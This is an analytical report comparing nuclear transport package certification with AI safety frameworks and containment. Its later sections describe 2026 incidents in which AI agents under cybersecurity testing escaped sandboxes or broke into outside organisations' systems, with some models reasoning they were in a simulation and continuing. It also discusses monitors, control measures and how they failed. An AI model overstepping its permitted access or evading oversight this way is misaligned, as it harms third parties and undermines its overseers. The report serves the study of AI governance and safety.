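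About 1 accident in 2,000 is worse than the tests, but only about 1 in 500,000 of those worse accidents would cause a leak, because casks are stronger than the tests require. None of the fires in the study caused a release. In the model, only rail casks carrying fuel without an inner welded canister leaked, and only in exceptionally severe impacts. The most exposed person would then receive less than 2 Sv, which the analysts said would not be fatal in the short term but is still a very serious dose, up to 40 times the 50 mSv used to set A1 and A2.

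The analysts point out that regulations, casks and shipping practices had hardly changed in 35 years, so the real risk per shipment had presumably stayed about the same. The estimates fell because the methods for calculating risk improved.

The one-in-a-billion figure is also too small to include ordinary mistakes. If one cask in a million travelled with a badly fitted lid and leaked in an otherwise harmless accident, such leaks would outnumber the calculated ones by a thousand to one. The figure is best read as the risk from crashes and fires to a correctly built, loaded and closed cask.

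### Fires longer than half an hour

On 18 July 2001 a freight train carrying hazardous chemicals derailed and caught fire in a tunnel under Baltimore, and firefighters took days to put it out. No nuclear material was on board, but critics of a planned waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada pointed out that spent fuel would have to travel by rail and that the standard fire test lasts only 30 minutes.

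The NRC had the Baltimore tunnel fire reconstructed. *The Performance of Spent Fuel Casks in Severe Tunnel Fires* describes how engineers estimated conditions in the tunnel with a fire simulator from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, then calculated how heat would flow through three cask designs. Adkins, Cuta and colleagues (2006), in *Spent Fuel Transportation Package Response to the Baltimore Tunnel Fire Scenario*, found that the larger casks would withstand the fire, partly because they contain so much metal, which heats up slowly. Some components of a smaller lorry cask could degrade, even if the cask was inside a freight container. The NRC's staff concluded that none of the casks would cause a significant radiation dose.

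The modellers placed the casks about 20 m from the source of the fire, because American rules require a buffer wagon between spent fuel and other hazardous cargo. That distance is reasonable for that train, but the model doesn't show what would happen to a cask engulfed in flames for several hours.

The fire certainly lasted longer than the test, but a cask does not fail as soon as the test time runs out. Lahs reports that a lorry cask could be engulfed in a fire of about 930 °C for over an hour before its lead or seals were at risk, and a rail cask for about 1 hour 20 minutes. Both times are longer than the test but much shorter than the longest fires on record.

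*Going the Distance* (2006), a report by a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, reached a similar view. The committee called the radiological risks of moving spent fuel well understood and generally low, with a possible exception for very long fires that fully engulf a package. It thought such fires very unlikely but could not rule them out based on accident records for other hazardous cargo. It asked the NRC to analyse them further and shippers to survey their routes for places where they could happen. It also suggested keeping trains with spent fuel away from trains with flammable cargo in tunnels.

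The NRC replied in a paper that borrowed the committee's title, *Going the Distance*, that further studies had confirmed that casks should withstand very severe fires without releasing fission products (the radioactive remains of split atoms). American railways also adopted a rule that keeps trains carrying spent fuel from passing trains of tank cars with flammable cargo in two-track tunnels. This rule is probably the most useful result of the dispute, since it lowers the risk even if the heat calculations are wrong.

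*Spent Fuel Transportation Package Response to the MacArthur Maze Fire Scenario* (Adkins, Cuta and colleagues, 2016) examined a 2007 petrol tanker fire that brought down a motorway ramp in Oakland, California.

### Other criticisms

The State of Nevada and other critics argue that the NRC's tests leave out some credible accidents and that individual casks may have fatal flaws. The National Academies committee partly agreed about the tests. It found that the tests' designers in the 1960s used the data then available on typical impacts and fires, and did not work out the worst conditions a package could meet. Some people who spoke to the committee wanted engineers to test full-size casks until they broke. The committee strongly supported full-scale testing but thought that deliberately destroying casks would reveal too little to justify the cost.

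Sabotage is the largest gap, because none of the accident statistics apply to it. Lahs mentions an experiment in which engineers attacked a cask with an explosive device 30 times heavier than a typical anti-tank weapon. The device would have cut a hole about 8 cm wide through the wall and the fuel, and released roughly 10 g of fuel in a form people could inhale. Lahs cites this to show that no accident comes close to such an attack, but it also shows that a deliberate attack can breach a cask, even though only a small part of the fuel would escape as fine dust. The committee could not examine security in depth because much of the information was secret, and it recommended an independent review by people with access to that information.

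There is less evidence about ageing packages. The committee heard that American experience with spent fuel was limited and that large shipping campaigns would use casks for longer, in more varied conditions. It noted that its finding of low risk depended on careful work and strict compliance with the regulations. Minor releases had occurred, but from obsolete packages no longer approved for spent fuel. Since 2018 the IAEA has required package designers to take ageing into account, but each seal still has to be inspected and maintained to make sure it is sound.

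### What the records contain

The U.S. Department of Transportation estimated in 1977 that 2.5 million packages of radioactive material moved in the country each year. Britain now ships about half a million packages a year and France nearly a million. The industry usually puts the world total at about 20 million consignments a year.

National databases collect the events that carriers, consignors and regulators report. Sandia has kept the American one, which has records from 1971 onwards. The British one goes back to 1958 and holds about a thousand events. Many entries involve problems other than crashes, such as wrong labels, missing papers, poorly fastened lids and contamination on the outside of flasks. In 1998 Germany suspended spent fuel shipments after it emerged that flasks had exceeded the surface contamination limit for years. The databases include only what people notice and report,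 so they probably undercount small faults.

Type A packages do break in accidents, typically when a forklift or an airport vehicle runs over a carton of medical material. The contents limit allows for such failures. In a much more severe accident in 1991, a lorry carrying fresh reactor fuel in Type A packages crashed at Springfield, Massachusetts, and burned for about three hours. The fire badly damaged the packages, but fresh uranium fuel is only weakly radioactive and the accident caused no radiological harm.

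The record for Type B packages is better, though much smaller. In 1971 a lorry carrying spent fuel left the road in Tennessee. The crash killed the driver and threw the cask clear, but the cask did not leak. The Congressional Research Service's *Transportation of Spent Nuclear Fuel* counts more than 1,000 past shipments in the United States and four accidents, none of which released radioactive material.

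Those figures can't confirm the risk studies, because no shipping record could be long enough to test an estimate of one in a billion. Zero releases in 1,000 shipments is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a release rate as high as about one in 330. About 25,000 spent fuel shipments have been counted worldwide, and even if none had leaked, that would only lower the upper limit to about one in 8,000.

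The IAEA and industry bodies such as WNTI often say that no accident in transit has ever had serious radiological consequences. The accidents described here support that statement, but some of the worst events in transit were not accidents of this kind. In 2002 a British company drove a cobalt-60 source from Leeds to Sellafield with a shielding plug missing, and it was luck that the narrow beam of radiation pointed down at the road for the whole journey. In 2013 thieves in Mexico stole a lorry carrying a hospital's old cobalt-60 source of about 100 TBq, some 250 times A1. The package was intact until they took it apart and removed the source from its shielding.

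### The capsule lost in Western Australia

In January 2023 a caesium-137 capsule 8 mm long and 6 mm wide fell off a lorry somewhere along a 1,400 km route in Western Australia. It came from a gauge that measured the density of iron ore at a Rio Tinto mine near Newman.

Contractors packed the gauge for repair on 10 January, and Rio Tinto said that a radiation check had confirmed the capsule was inside. The lorry left on 12 January and reached Perth on 16 January. Workers opened the package on 25 January and found the gauge in pieces, with the capsule, a mounting bolt and several screws missing. The authorities believed that vibration had loosened the fasteners and that the capsule had fallen out through the bolt hole.

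The state warned the public on 27 January. On 1 February a search vehicle travelling at about 70 km/h detected the radiation south of Newman, and searchers found the capsule about 2 m from the edge of the road. Nobody is known to have been harmed.

The capsule held 19 GBq (0.019 TBq), about 1% of the A1 value of 2 TBq. If it qualified as special form, as capsules in industrial gauges generally do, it was just below the 20 GBq limit for a single instrument in an excepted package. Gauges like this normally travel as Type A because the dose-rate limits for excepted packages are hard to meet with such a source.

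The dose model behind A1 gives a rate of about 1 mSv per hour at 1 metre from the bare capsule. At 1 cm the rate would have been around 10 Sv per hour, so someone who put it in a pocket could have been burned within an hour. A1 is based on half an hour's exposure at a metre and was not meant to cover a shiny object that a passer-by might pick up and keep.

The contents were well within the limit, and the capsule appears to have stayed intact. The fastenings that held the source in its housing and the housing in its package failed. The IAEA requires bolts and closures to withstand the vibration of routine transport, but none of the Type A tests involves shaking the package. A check on arrival would have revealed the loss nine days earlier, whether the main fault lay in the gauge's design or in how the contractors prepared it.

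### The iridium shipment from Sweden

At the end of December 2001, Studsvik, a Swedish nuclear company, sent a package of iridium-192 by air to a maker of radiography sources near New Orleans. It passed through Paris and Memphis, and freight workers handled it as ordinary hazardous cargo. When it arrived on 2 January 2002, the customer's staff measured a very high dose rate and isolated the package. Estimates of the highest dose rate on its surface reached sieverts per hour, compared with a limit of 2 mSv per hour.

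The package held about 366 TBq of iridium-192. A Type A package can carry at most 1 TBq of it, the A1 limit for special form material, so this shipment travelled in a Type B package. Without shielding, that much iridium would give someone a metre away a potentially fatal dose in less than ten minutes.

Investigators found that inner holders had come open and thin iridium discs had spilled into a part of the package with much less shielding. The dose rate was apparently normal when the package left Sweden, so the holders probably opened on the way. The containment system kept all the iridium inside the package, but the shielding failed because the contents had moved.

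Nobody developed radiation sickness. According to French estimates, one handler at the Paris airport received up to about 100 mSv, twice the dose that the Q system allows for a bystander at a severe accident. This package had not been in an accident.

The immediate fault was in how the inner holders were loaded and closed. The design contributed, since the shielding depended on screw lids staying shut through several days of vibration and handling. The outer package had passed the accident tests, but the discs escaped from their holders during a routine journey, and no one knew until the customer's staff took a radiation reading in Louisiana.

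## How AI safeguards are matched to models today

No regulator approves a container for an AI model before the model goes into it. The companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI systems, mostly write their own rules. A company describes a dangerous ability in advance, tests new models for it, and strengthens its safeguards if a model has or might have it. This description, called a capability threshold, serves roughly the same purpose as the A1 and A2 limits for a package.

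Some safeguards protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's other protections. Others stop users from getting dangerous help, and a newer group restrains the model itself. Comparing these schemes with the transport rules requires knowing what serves as the contents limit, whether the safeguard standard exists independently of any model, and who checks it.

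### Anthropic: from lists of controls to arguments

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its first policy in September 2023. The early versions were the closest equivalent in AI to the graded series of radioactive transport packages, because they set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs) with lists of required controls. From October 2024, "ASL" referred only to groups of safeguards, rather than to both safeguards and models. ASL-3 therefore became a set of safeguards that a model would need once it crossed certain thresholds.

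Many of the ASL-3 security controls would be the same whatever the model could do. Anthropic's policy page (2026) lists plans to require several people to authorise any access to the weights, allow only approved software on staff computers, and use fake weights to bait intruders. But the model's abilities did influence how strong an attacker the tier had to stop. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers it had to stop. It reasoned that the main danger from weapons-related abilities was large numbers of users getting round the safeguards on a model they could already reach, and that the few employees capable of stealing it added little to that danger. The IAEA similarly exempts Type A packages from the fire test because their contents can do only limited harm.

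Anthropic stopped specifying future tiers this way in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a complete rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026. The company explains in the current version, 3.4 (2026), that a fixed list of controls for future abilities proved "overly rigid". For each threshold, the policy now describes the argument that a developer should be able to make.

| Threshold | What the developer should argue convincingly |
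|---|---|
| AI can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether by using the product or by stealing the weights |
| AI can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | The same, but against well-funded and well-staffed groups |
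| People rely heavily on AI that has access to sensitive assets and could plausibly commit serious sabotage | The AI will not carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely |
| AI can replace whole research teams or dramatically speed up their work | Neither states, nor the developer's own staff, nor the AI itself will become a likely cause of catastrophe |

The arguments in the right-hand column are recommendations to the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them on its own, and its plans are more modest. Under its previous policy, it had promised to reduce its models' risks to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Now it promises to delay development in narrower circumstances, for example when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a model over the research threshold. It also publishes a list of safety goals,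 but GovAI, a research institute for AI governance, points out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that these are not hard commitments.

The research threshold is an example of a capability threshold that is very different from a number in a table. It is met if Anthropic's models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects AI progress at double its earlier rate, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the increase. If a normal year brings a 3-fold increase in computing power and a 3-fold gain in efficiency, total progress is 9-fold. Doubling the rate fits two such years into one, so progress is 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

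In November 2026 Anthropic decided that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article, quotes a company filing of 10 November that bases the decision on expected future models and the overall rate of progress, not on what current models have done. A day earlier the company had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not itself meet the threshold. The transport equivalent would be reclassifying a shipper because of what it expects to ship next year.

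The measurement was also close to the threshold. According to Zinner, Anthropic had put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2 in August. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, reviewed the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations thought it probably had not. A package with 0.49 TBq of caesium-137 powder is about as close to the 2025 Edition's A2 of 0.5 TBq, but the becquerel, unlike the acceleration factor, has an agreed definition.

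Anthropic can test some of its safeguards more directly. One of its goals was an internal method that would find at least as many ways round its weapons filters as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as complete on 6 October 2026, after a comparison with the bounty programmes it ran from April to September. This is a real test of a safeguard, but the internal method could pass more easily if the outsiders found few ways round the filters.

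Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and some internal ones as of a given date. Its chief executive and one other senior officer decide whether the report's argument is good enough. Anthropic must arrange an outside review if the report covers a model over the research threshold and omits too much for readers to judge its conclusions themselves, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, asks for one. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they cannot stop a release. They publish their findings, though a review requested by the trust may stay private.

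The two November statements leave it unclear whether the research threshold now requires a review. The rule applies when a model crosses the threshold, but Anthropic has said that the company has met the threshold and that its newest model has not.

### OpenAI and GPT-6 Astra

In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. The 2025 version had no finished safeguard standard for Critical and committed OpenAI to halt further development until one was specified.

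OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) reported that the company could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI based this on a few days of internal tests and on expert assessments. Treating "cannot rule out" as a reason to act resembles the IAEA's use of default values for unidentified loads, where missing information leads to stricter treatment.

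OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) defines Critical as the ability, given suitable tools and access, to find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. By 1 September OpenAI was sure that Astra met this definition, and it was the first model the company put at this level. Before then, OpenAI had suspended some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August.

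OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first warning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports significantly stronger protections against harmful cyber activity. OpenAI appears to have worked out much of its Critical standard when it already had the model, whereas a Type B cask is built before anyone asks what may go in it.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework after one of its unreleased models broke into another company's systems during a test. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company's practices fit Californian and European law. It covers models that OpenAI has released and, for the risk that a model might evade oversight, some that it uses only internally. When it published the document in May, OpenAI (2026) said the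 Preparedness Framework was still the foundation.

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a group of employees reviews the evidence on models' abilities and safeguards and advises the company's leaders, who decide. A board committee oversees them.

### Google DeepMind and the European code

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, sets Critical Capability Levels, which are abilities that could lead to severe harm if the company took no further steps to prevent it. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, dated 17 April 2026, added Tracked Capability Levels, apparently to follow abilities before they become critical.

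In the version before that, from September 2025, Google used a security scale from the research organisation RAND, recommending about level 2 for AI that could help with weapons and about level 4 for AI that could automate AI research. That is the closest any of the three companies came to the transport model, because the security standard came from someone else and didn't refer to Google's models. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, welcomes a tougher "Security Level 2+" in the new version but finds the governance section thin and the company still reliant on its own judgement.

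Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as posing systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, unless the developer can show otherwise. People can count these operations without knowing what harm the model could do, just as they can measure activity in becquerels without knowing what harm the radioactive material could do. The Q system relates activity to an expected dose, but the EU has no equivalent for relating training operations to expected harm. Efficient training can also produce a more capable model with fewer operations.

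Developers of such models can follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission in 2025. Signatories must define a security goal that states which attackers their protections should stop, including outside hackers and insiders. The code counts theft or sabotage by the model itself as an insider threat. An appendix lists measures for protecting model weights, but developers may substitute others that achieve the same objectives.

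The code exempts a model from its security duties if it is less capable than one whose weights anybody can download, since a thief would gain little from it. A developer can rely on evidence about an existing model if the new one is similarly safe, much as a package designer can reuse old drop tests for lighter contents. Developers must also bring in independent evaluators unless the new model is similarly safe or they have searched and found nobody qualified. Developers report to the Commission's AI Office, which, unlike the other reviewers described so far, belongs to a government with power to impose fines.

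| Scheme | What plays the part of the contents limit | Is the safeguard standard independent of the model? | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Thresholds described in words, and a doubling of the pace of progress | Partly for present safeguards. For future ones, the developer makes an argument about its own models | Company executives, with outside review in some cases |
| OpenAI | High and Critical thresholds | Partly at High. OpenAI had no finished standard for Critical in 2025 | An internal advisory group, company leaders and a board committee |
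| Google DeepMind | Critical Capability Levels | Largely for the security of weights, less so for other safeguards | Mainly the company itself |
| EU code | 10²⁵ operations in training, then an assessment of the model | The objectives are general, but each developer sets its own security goal | Independent evaluators, with exceptions, and the EU's AI Office |

None of these limits works like A2, which a consignor can look up and apply in an afternoon. Capability tests also tend to give a lower bound on a model's abilities, because the model may do better with different instructions or tools. In February 2026 Anthropic said it was getting harder to rule out that a new model had reached its old research threshold, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like.

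### RAND's security levels

Google borrowed the scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues. They identified 38 distinct ways to attack model weights, including hacking, bribery and physical break-ins. They defined five security levels by the strongest attack that a system could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough scale of the attack |
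|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | One capable person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional looking for an opportunity | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal gang or insider | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking organisation on an ordinary operation | About 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | One of the most capable states on a top-priority operation | About 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

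The security levels are the closest thing AI has to Type A, B and C packages. They are based on what the system withstands and don't take into account what the weights can do, so a data centre could in principle reach SL3 without holding a model.

The choice of security level depends on the model. Anthropic thinks that models over its thresholds for new weapons or automated research would probably need security roughly in line with SL4. It also says the requirement depends on which dangerous actors remain outside an enforced safety regime. If the leading developers all joined such a regime, they would no longer need to treat one another as threats, and the required level might fall. Transport rules do not waive a package's fire test because of agreements between other parties.

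RAND's security levels have no standard test comparable to the drop test for transport packages. The controls RAND proposed for each level reflect its researchers' best judgement of what would stop each kind of attacker, and two inspectors could disagree about whether a particular system meets a level. Hired hackers can imitate an SL2 attack fairly well, but nobody is going to spend $1 billion and several years rehearsing an SL5 attack. A claim to SL5 would therefore have to rest mostly on analysis, as claims about casks in extreme fires do.

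Attackers are also changing, whereas the gravity that package designers plan for is constant. An ability like the one OpenAI found in Astra could let a handful of people mount an operation that needed a much larger team in 2024. RAND defined its levels by the strength of the operation, so their meaning would stay the same, but more people could carry out an SL3 or SL4 attack.

When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) cited RAND's judgement that SL5 was not currently possible to explain why one company could not meet the strictest standards alone. By April it had started several ambitious security research projects, and in November it was setting up new computing systems to protect weights better, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. These are plans and improvements, and RAND set up no scheme to certify anyone against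 its levels, so a developer that describes its security as aligned with SL2 or SL3 is mostly making a claim about itself.

Security that stops a foreign intelligence service from stealing a model may do little to contain a model that has permission to write code and run programs inside the company. Someone would need to define a separate set of levels based on what a model might attempt from the inside.

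### Safety cases

The alternative to a tier is a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The method came to AI from other safety-critical industries. Because a safety case covers a particular system in a particular use, it is more like a Type B certificate, which names its contents, than a Type A limit.

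OpenAI moved towards this approach in 2026. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August, described work on stronger monitoring, containment and alignment (getting a model to pursue the aims its developers intend) at every stage of training. In September OpenAI went further, saying that safety cases covering alignment training, containment and monitoring should come before frontier training runs.

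A safety case for a training run, unlike one for a release, is written before the model exists. The developer knows the data, the computing power and the behaviour of earlier models, but has to predict what the new model will be able to do. Each run still gets its own safety case, so containment that was good enough for the last model is not automatically approved for the next.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* for August 2026 makes eight main claims about the risk that the company's models might act against their developers' intentions. Several are about the models themselves, including that they are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly and that severe, unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely. Others are about safeguards, such as monitoring and sandboxes (closed computing environments), which would limit the damage if the models did misbehave.

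Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent catastrophic harm if a model had severe, hidden misalignment that affected all its behaviour. Its overall confidence therefore depends mostly on evidence about the particular models. A containment tier designed without reference to any model would lack that evidence, so it would need much stronger safeguards to justify the same confidence.

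Anthropic's list of limitations also includes three doubts about the contents, which here are the models themselves. The models may have more covert ability than Anthropic believes, may recognise tests more often than it thinks, and may change suddenly in their abilities and tendencies as they get bigger.

### Who could act as the certifier

A Type B package needs approval from a competent authority that can refuse it. Several bodies are candidates for that role in AI, but most of them can only give an opinion.

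In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that developers take in embedded evaluators, outsiders with the kind of access that employees have. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) reports that Anthropic has begun working with them. This access matters because much of the evidence stays inside the companies. METR could interview Anthropic's staff and study its internal data, but according to Zinner the company's redactions kept METR from disclosing, among other things, the forecasts for future models. Anthropic based its November decision on those forecasts.

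Anthropic also commissions a third party about once a year to check whether it has followed its own procedures. The reviewer could confirm that every report was on time and every signature in place without judging whether the models were safe.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they use outside parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures to reduce them. As passed, the act did not require them to hire an auditor. Developers can face penalties for breaking the frameworks they write.

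The federal government has chosen a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is not legally enforceable, so if an auditor told a board that its company's controls were failing, the board would be free to carry on.

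Amodei now wants to go further, with "rigorous, mandatory testing" by government agencies or organisations they license, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story. He would also block the training or deployment of models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Of all these proposals, this comes closest to a competent authority, because somebody outside the company could say no. Anthropic also put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, but it chose the length of the delay itself and will decide in January whether that was long enough.

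## Whether an AI containment tier could be certified in advance

Certifying a containment tier in advance would mean testing a set of safeguards once, then letting developers use it for any model below a stated limit. Several published proposals cover part of this idea. None of them seems to compare AI containment levels with transport packages, although an obscure comparison may exist. The element-by-element comparison, the worked example of a tier, and the lessons drawn for them from the 2026 incidents are therefore this report's own reasoning.

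### The nearest proposals

*Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017) offers advice on building reliable sandboxes for intelligent programs "of all levels", which amounts to seeking a container that works regardless of its contents.

Two later proposals include parts of a transport-style scheme but apply them to the model. The Future of Life Institute (2023), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, proposed a ladder of safety levels, two of which start at 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ training operations or at particular abilities. From the lower of these two, a national authority would have to approve the developer's safety plan beforehand, along with a calculation showing that the risk of major harm stays below an authorised level. The proposal therefore has a contents limit and a numerical pass mark, but the authority would still approve one model at a time.

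*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes that regulators approve each frontier model, and warns that a firm might deploy a different model from the one approved. A tier certified for everything below a limit is less vulnerable to this substitution, because swapping one permitted model for another would break no rule.

Comparisons between AI governance and nuclear regulation in general are common. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews work that borrows from reactor safety, liability law and incident reporting, and finds that researchers who study domestic safety rules are quite optimistic that AI regulators can adapt proven frameworks.

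Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, come closest to certifying a container for any model. They deal with the layer of ordinary software that receives an AI agent's requests and carries them out. They prove nothing about the model itself, which may return any request from a fixed list, in any order and for any reason. The argument has three steps:

1. A simplified description of the layer never breaks the safety policy, whatever sequence of requests arrives.
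2. Every step the real layer takes matches a step in the simplified description, given the same request.
3. Whenever the simplified step obeys the policy, the matching real step obeys it too.

The real layer therefore obeys the policy for every possible sequence of requests, so a more capable model has no advantage. Moon and Varshney proved this for PocketFlow, a very small framework for building agents, with only four kinds of request. An agent could read files in only one folder, use only approved tools and take a limited number of steps. Proof-checking software took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds to check each part of the program.

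The guarantee holds only if everything that reaches the outside world passes through this layer, and it does not cover faults in the operating system or hardware. It also weakens as the list of permitted requests grows. If one permitted request is "run any command", the proof guarantees almost nothing, because that request includes all the others.

The policy can also be wrong. Moon and Varshney had language models write the specifications. In one experiment, a model that could see the program's code left a field empty, so the safety rule about that field held trivially and all the automated checks passed. A container certified that way would have a valid proof but would lack the protection the rule was meant to provide.

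### Guarding weights and confining a running model

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores the companies' policies, treats containment as mostly information security, meaning control over who can access a model. For loss-of-control risks, it also includes confining an AI agent. The case for certifying a tier in advance is much stronger for information security than for confining an agent.

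Stored model weights are a file, and the threat to them comes from outside. An inspector could test a data centre's security by hiring the same attackers, with the same budget, whether it held a dummy file or a frontier model. Inspectors could therefore, at least in principle, certify a data centre to RAND's security levels for any model, once someone turned those levels into tests.

A cap on the rate of outgoing data protects a large model better than a small one. If a data centre lets out no more than 1 MB per second, a thief needs more than 11 days to copy a terabyte of weights, but under 3 hours to copy 10 GB. A certificate that relied on such a cap would therefore need to set a minimum size for the weights.

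The other condition is that no running model can access the store. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, agents in the company's tests gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. Agents with such access are insiders, and a certificate based on outside attackers would not cover them.

A running AI model acts on its container from the inside. Some radioactive loads do too, by producing heat and gas, and this is one reason the transport rules require case-by-case approval for them.

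It is easier to certify a package for heat than a sandbox for a capable AI model. Watts from different radionuclides add up, and heat flows through a wall according to known equations. A capable model with tools can try one route out after another, searching for weak points as engineers do when they look for the weakest angle in a drop test. The test would have to get harder as models became more able, so no single fixed test could cover all of them.

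Once a developer releases a model's weights for anyone to download, there is no containment left to certify. Released weights most resemble the contents of an excepted package, whose safety depends on its contents being unable to do much harm. OpenAI expects that many outside models, including open ones, will soon have abilities comparable to those of its July agents.

### What happened in 2026

Five organisations reported that AI agents had taken unauthorised action against outsiders during cybersecurity tests.

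| Who ran or commissioned the test | When | Outcome | Official cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July | Agents broke into Hugging Face and parts of OpenAI's own research systems | Misaligned behaviour, reduced safeguards and previously unknown software flaws |
| Anthropic | From April | Three models entered the systems of three organisations | Internet access left open by mistake at an outside evaluator |
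| Google | May | Gemini entered the systems of three companies | The same fault at the same evaluator |
| Meta | Disclosed in August | Muse Spark entered one company's systems | The same fault at the same evaluator |
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | 25–28 July | Agents took 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations | Several, including deliberately open internet access and no monitoring built for the test |

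The breach of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets, is the hardest case for advance certification. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox, but the agents still escaped. An internal team had noticed disallowed internet access in late May, more than six weeks before the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs.

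OpenAI also found that its software for monitoring a model's written reasoning was not running on these tests. If it had been, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In a later experiment, a model compromised infrastructure less than one-hundredth as often when it ran with the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT. The sandbox was therefore only part of what contained the model, and a certificate for the sandbox alone would omit much of the containment.

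The Anthropic, Google and Meta cases had little to do with how strong the containment was. All three companies used Irregular, an Israeli firm that tests the security of AI models. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that Anthropic's models were told they had no internet access when they did. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model entered a real organisation's systems. In one, the model published harmful software that ran on 15 outside computers.

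*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026) quotes Irregular as saying that Meta's case was the "exact same" problem and did not involve a sandbox escape. *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (Hamit, 2026) reports that OpenAI had a similar incident with Irregular, separate from the Hugging Face breach.

Google's incidents were the last to become public. Irregular notified the company in late July, but Google confirmed them only on 18 September. According to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), Google did not think it had to tell the public because the companies had suffered no damage. A source cited in Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026) said that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on test procedures and safeguards.

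The models behaved differently when exposed to the same fault. Google says that Gemini stopped each time there were signs that the systems were real. Anthropic reports that its newest model also stopped, while Opus 4.7 carried on and Mythos 5 reasoned its way back to concluding that it was in a simulation. Anthropic rightly cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

AISI, a government body that tests frontier models, has better evidence. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of one exercise with seven models. Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 included unauthorised actions, as did one of the 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models had none in 44 runs. A certifier who had tested the set-up with only those five models could have concluded, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate was at most about 7%, but the rate with Mythos 5 was 21%.

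The most serious attempt was to get malicious code into a public software project, and a human reviewer rejected it. No agent tried to break out of AISI's sandbox. AISI staff had opened the internet connection so that the agents could download tools.

These cases match two of the ways Moon and Varshney expect a verified container to fail. At OpenAI and Irregular, actions reached the outside world by a route nobody had meant to allow. At AISI, the route was allowed, but the policy did not rule out what the agents did with it.

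### The transport scheme piece by piece

| Piece of the scheme | In transport | Nearest thing in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of hazard | Activity as a fraction of A1 or A2, which adds up across a mixture | Training operations, or comparison with a reference model |
| Accident scenario | A bystander 1 m from a wrecked package for 30 minutes | None agreed, though the 2026 incidents suggest some |
| Reproducible test | Fixed drops, fires and immersion | Attacks by hired experts or by other models |
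| Pass mark | No more than one A2 lost in a week | No break-outs in a stated number of attempts |
| Default for unknown contents | A very low limit | Treating a dangerous ability as present until tests rule it out |
| Route for exceptions | Special arrangement, with equal overall safety | Case-by-case decisions by developers and testers |

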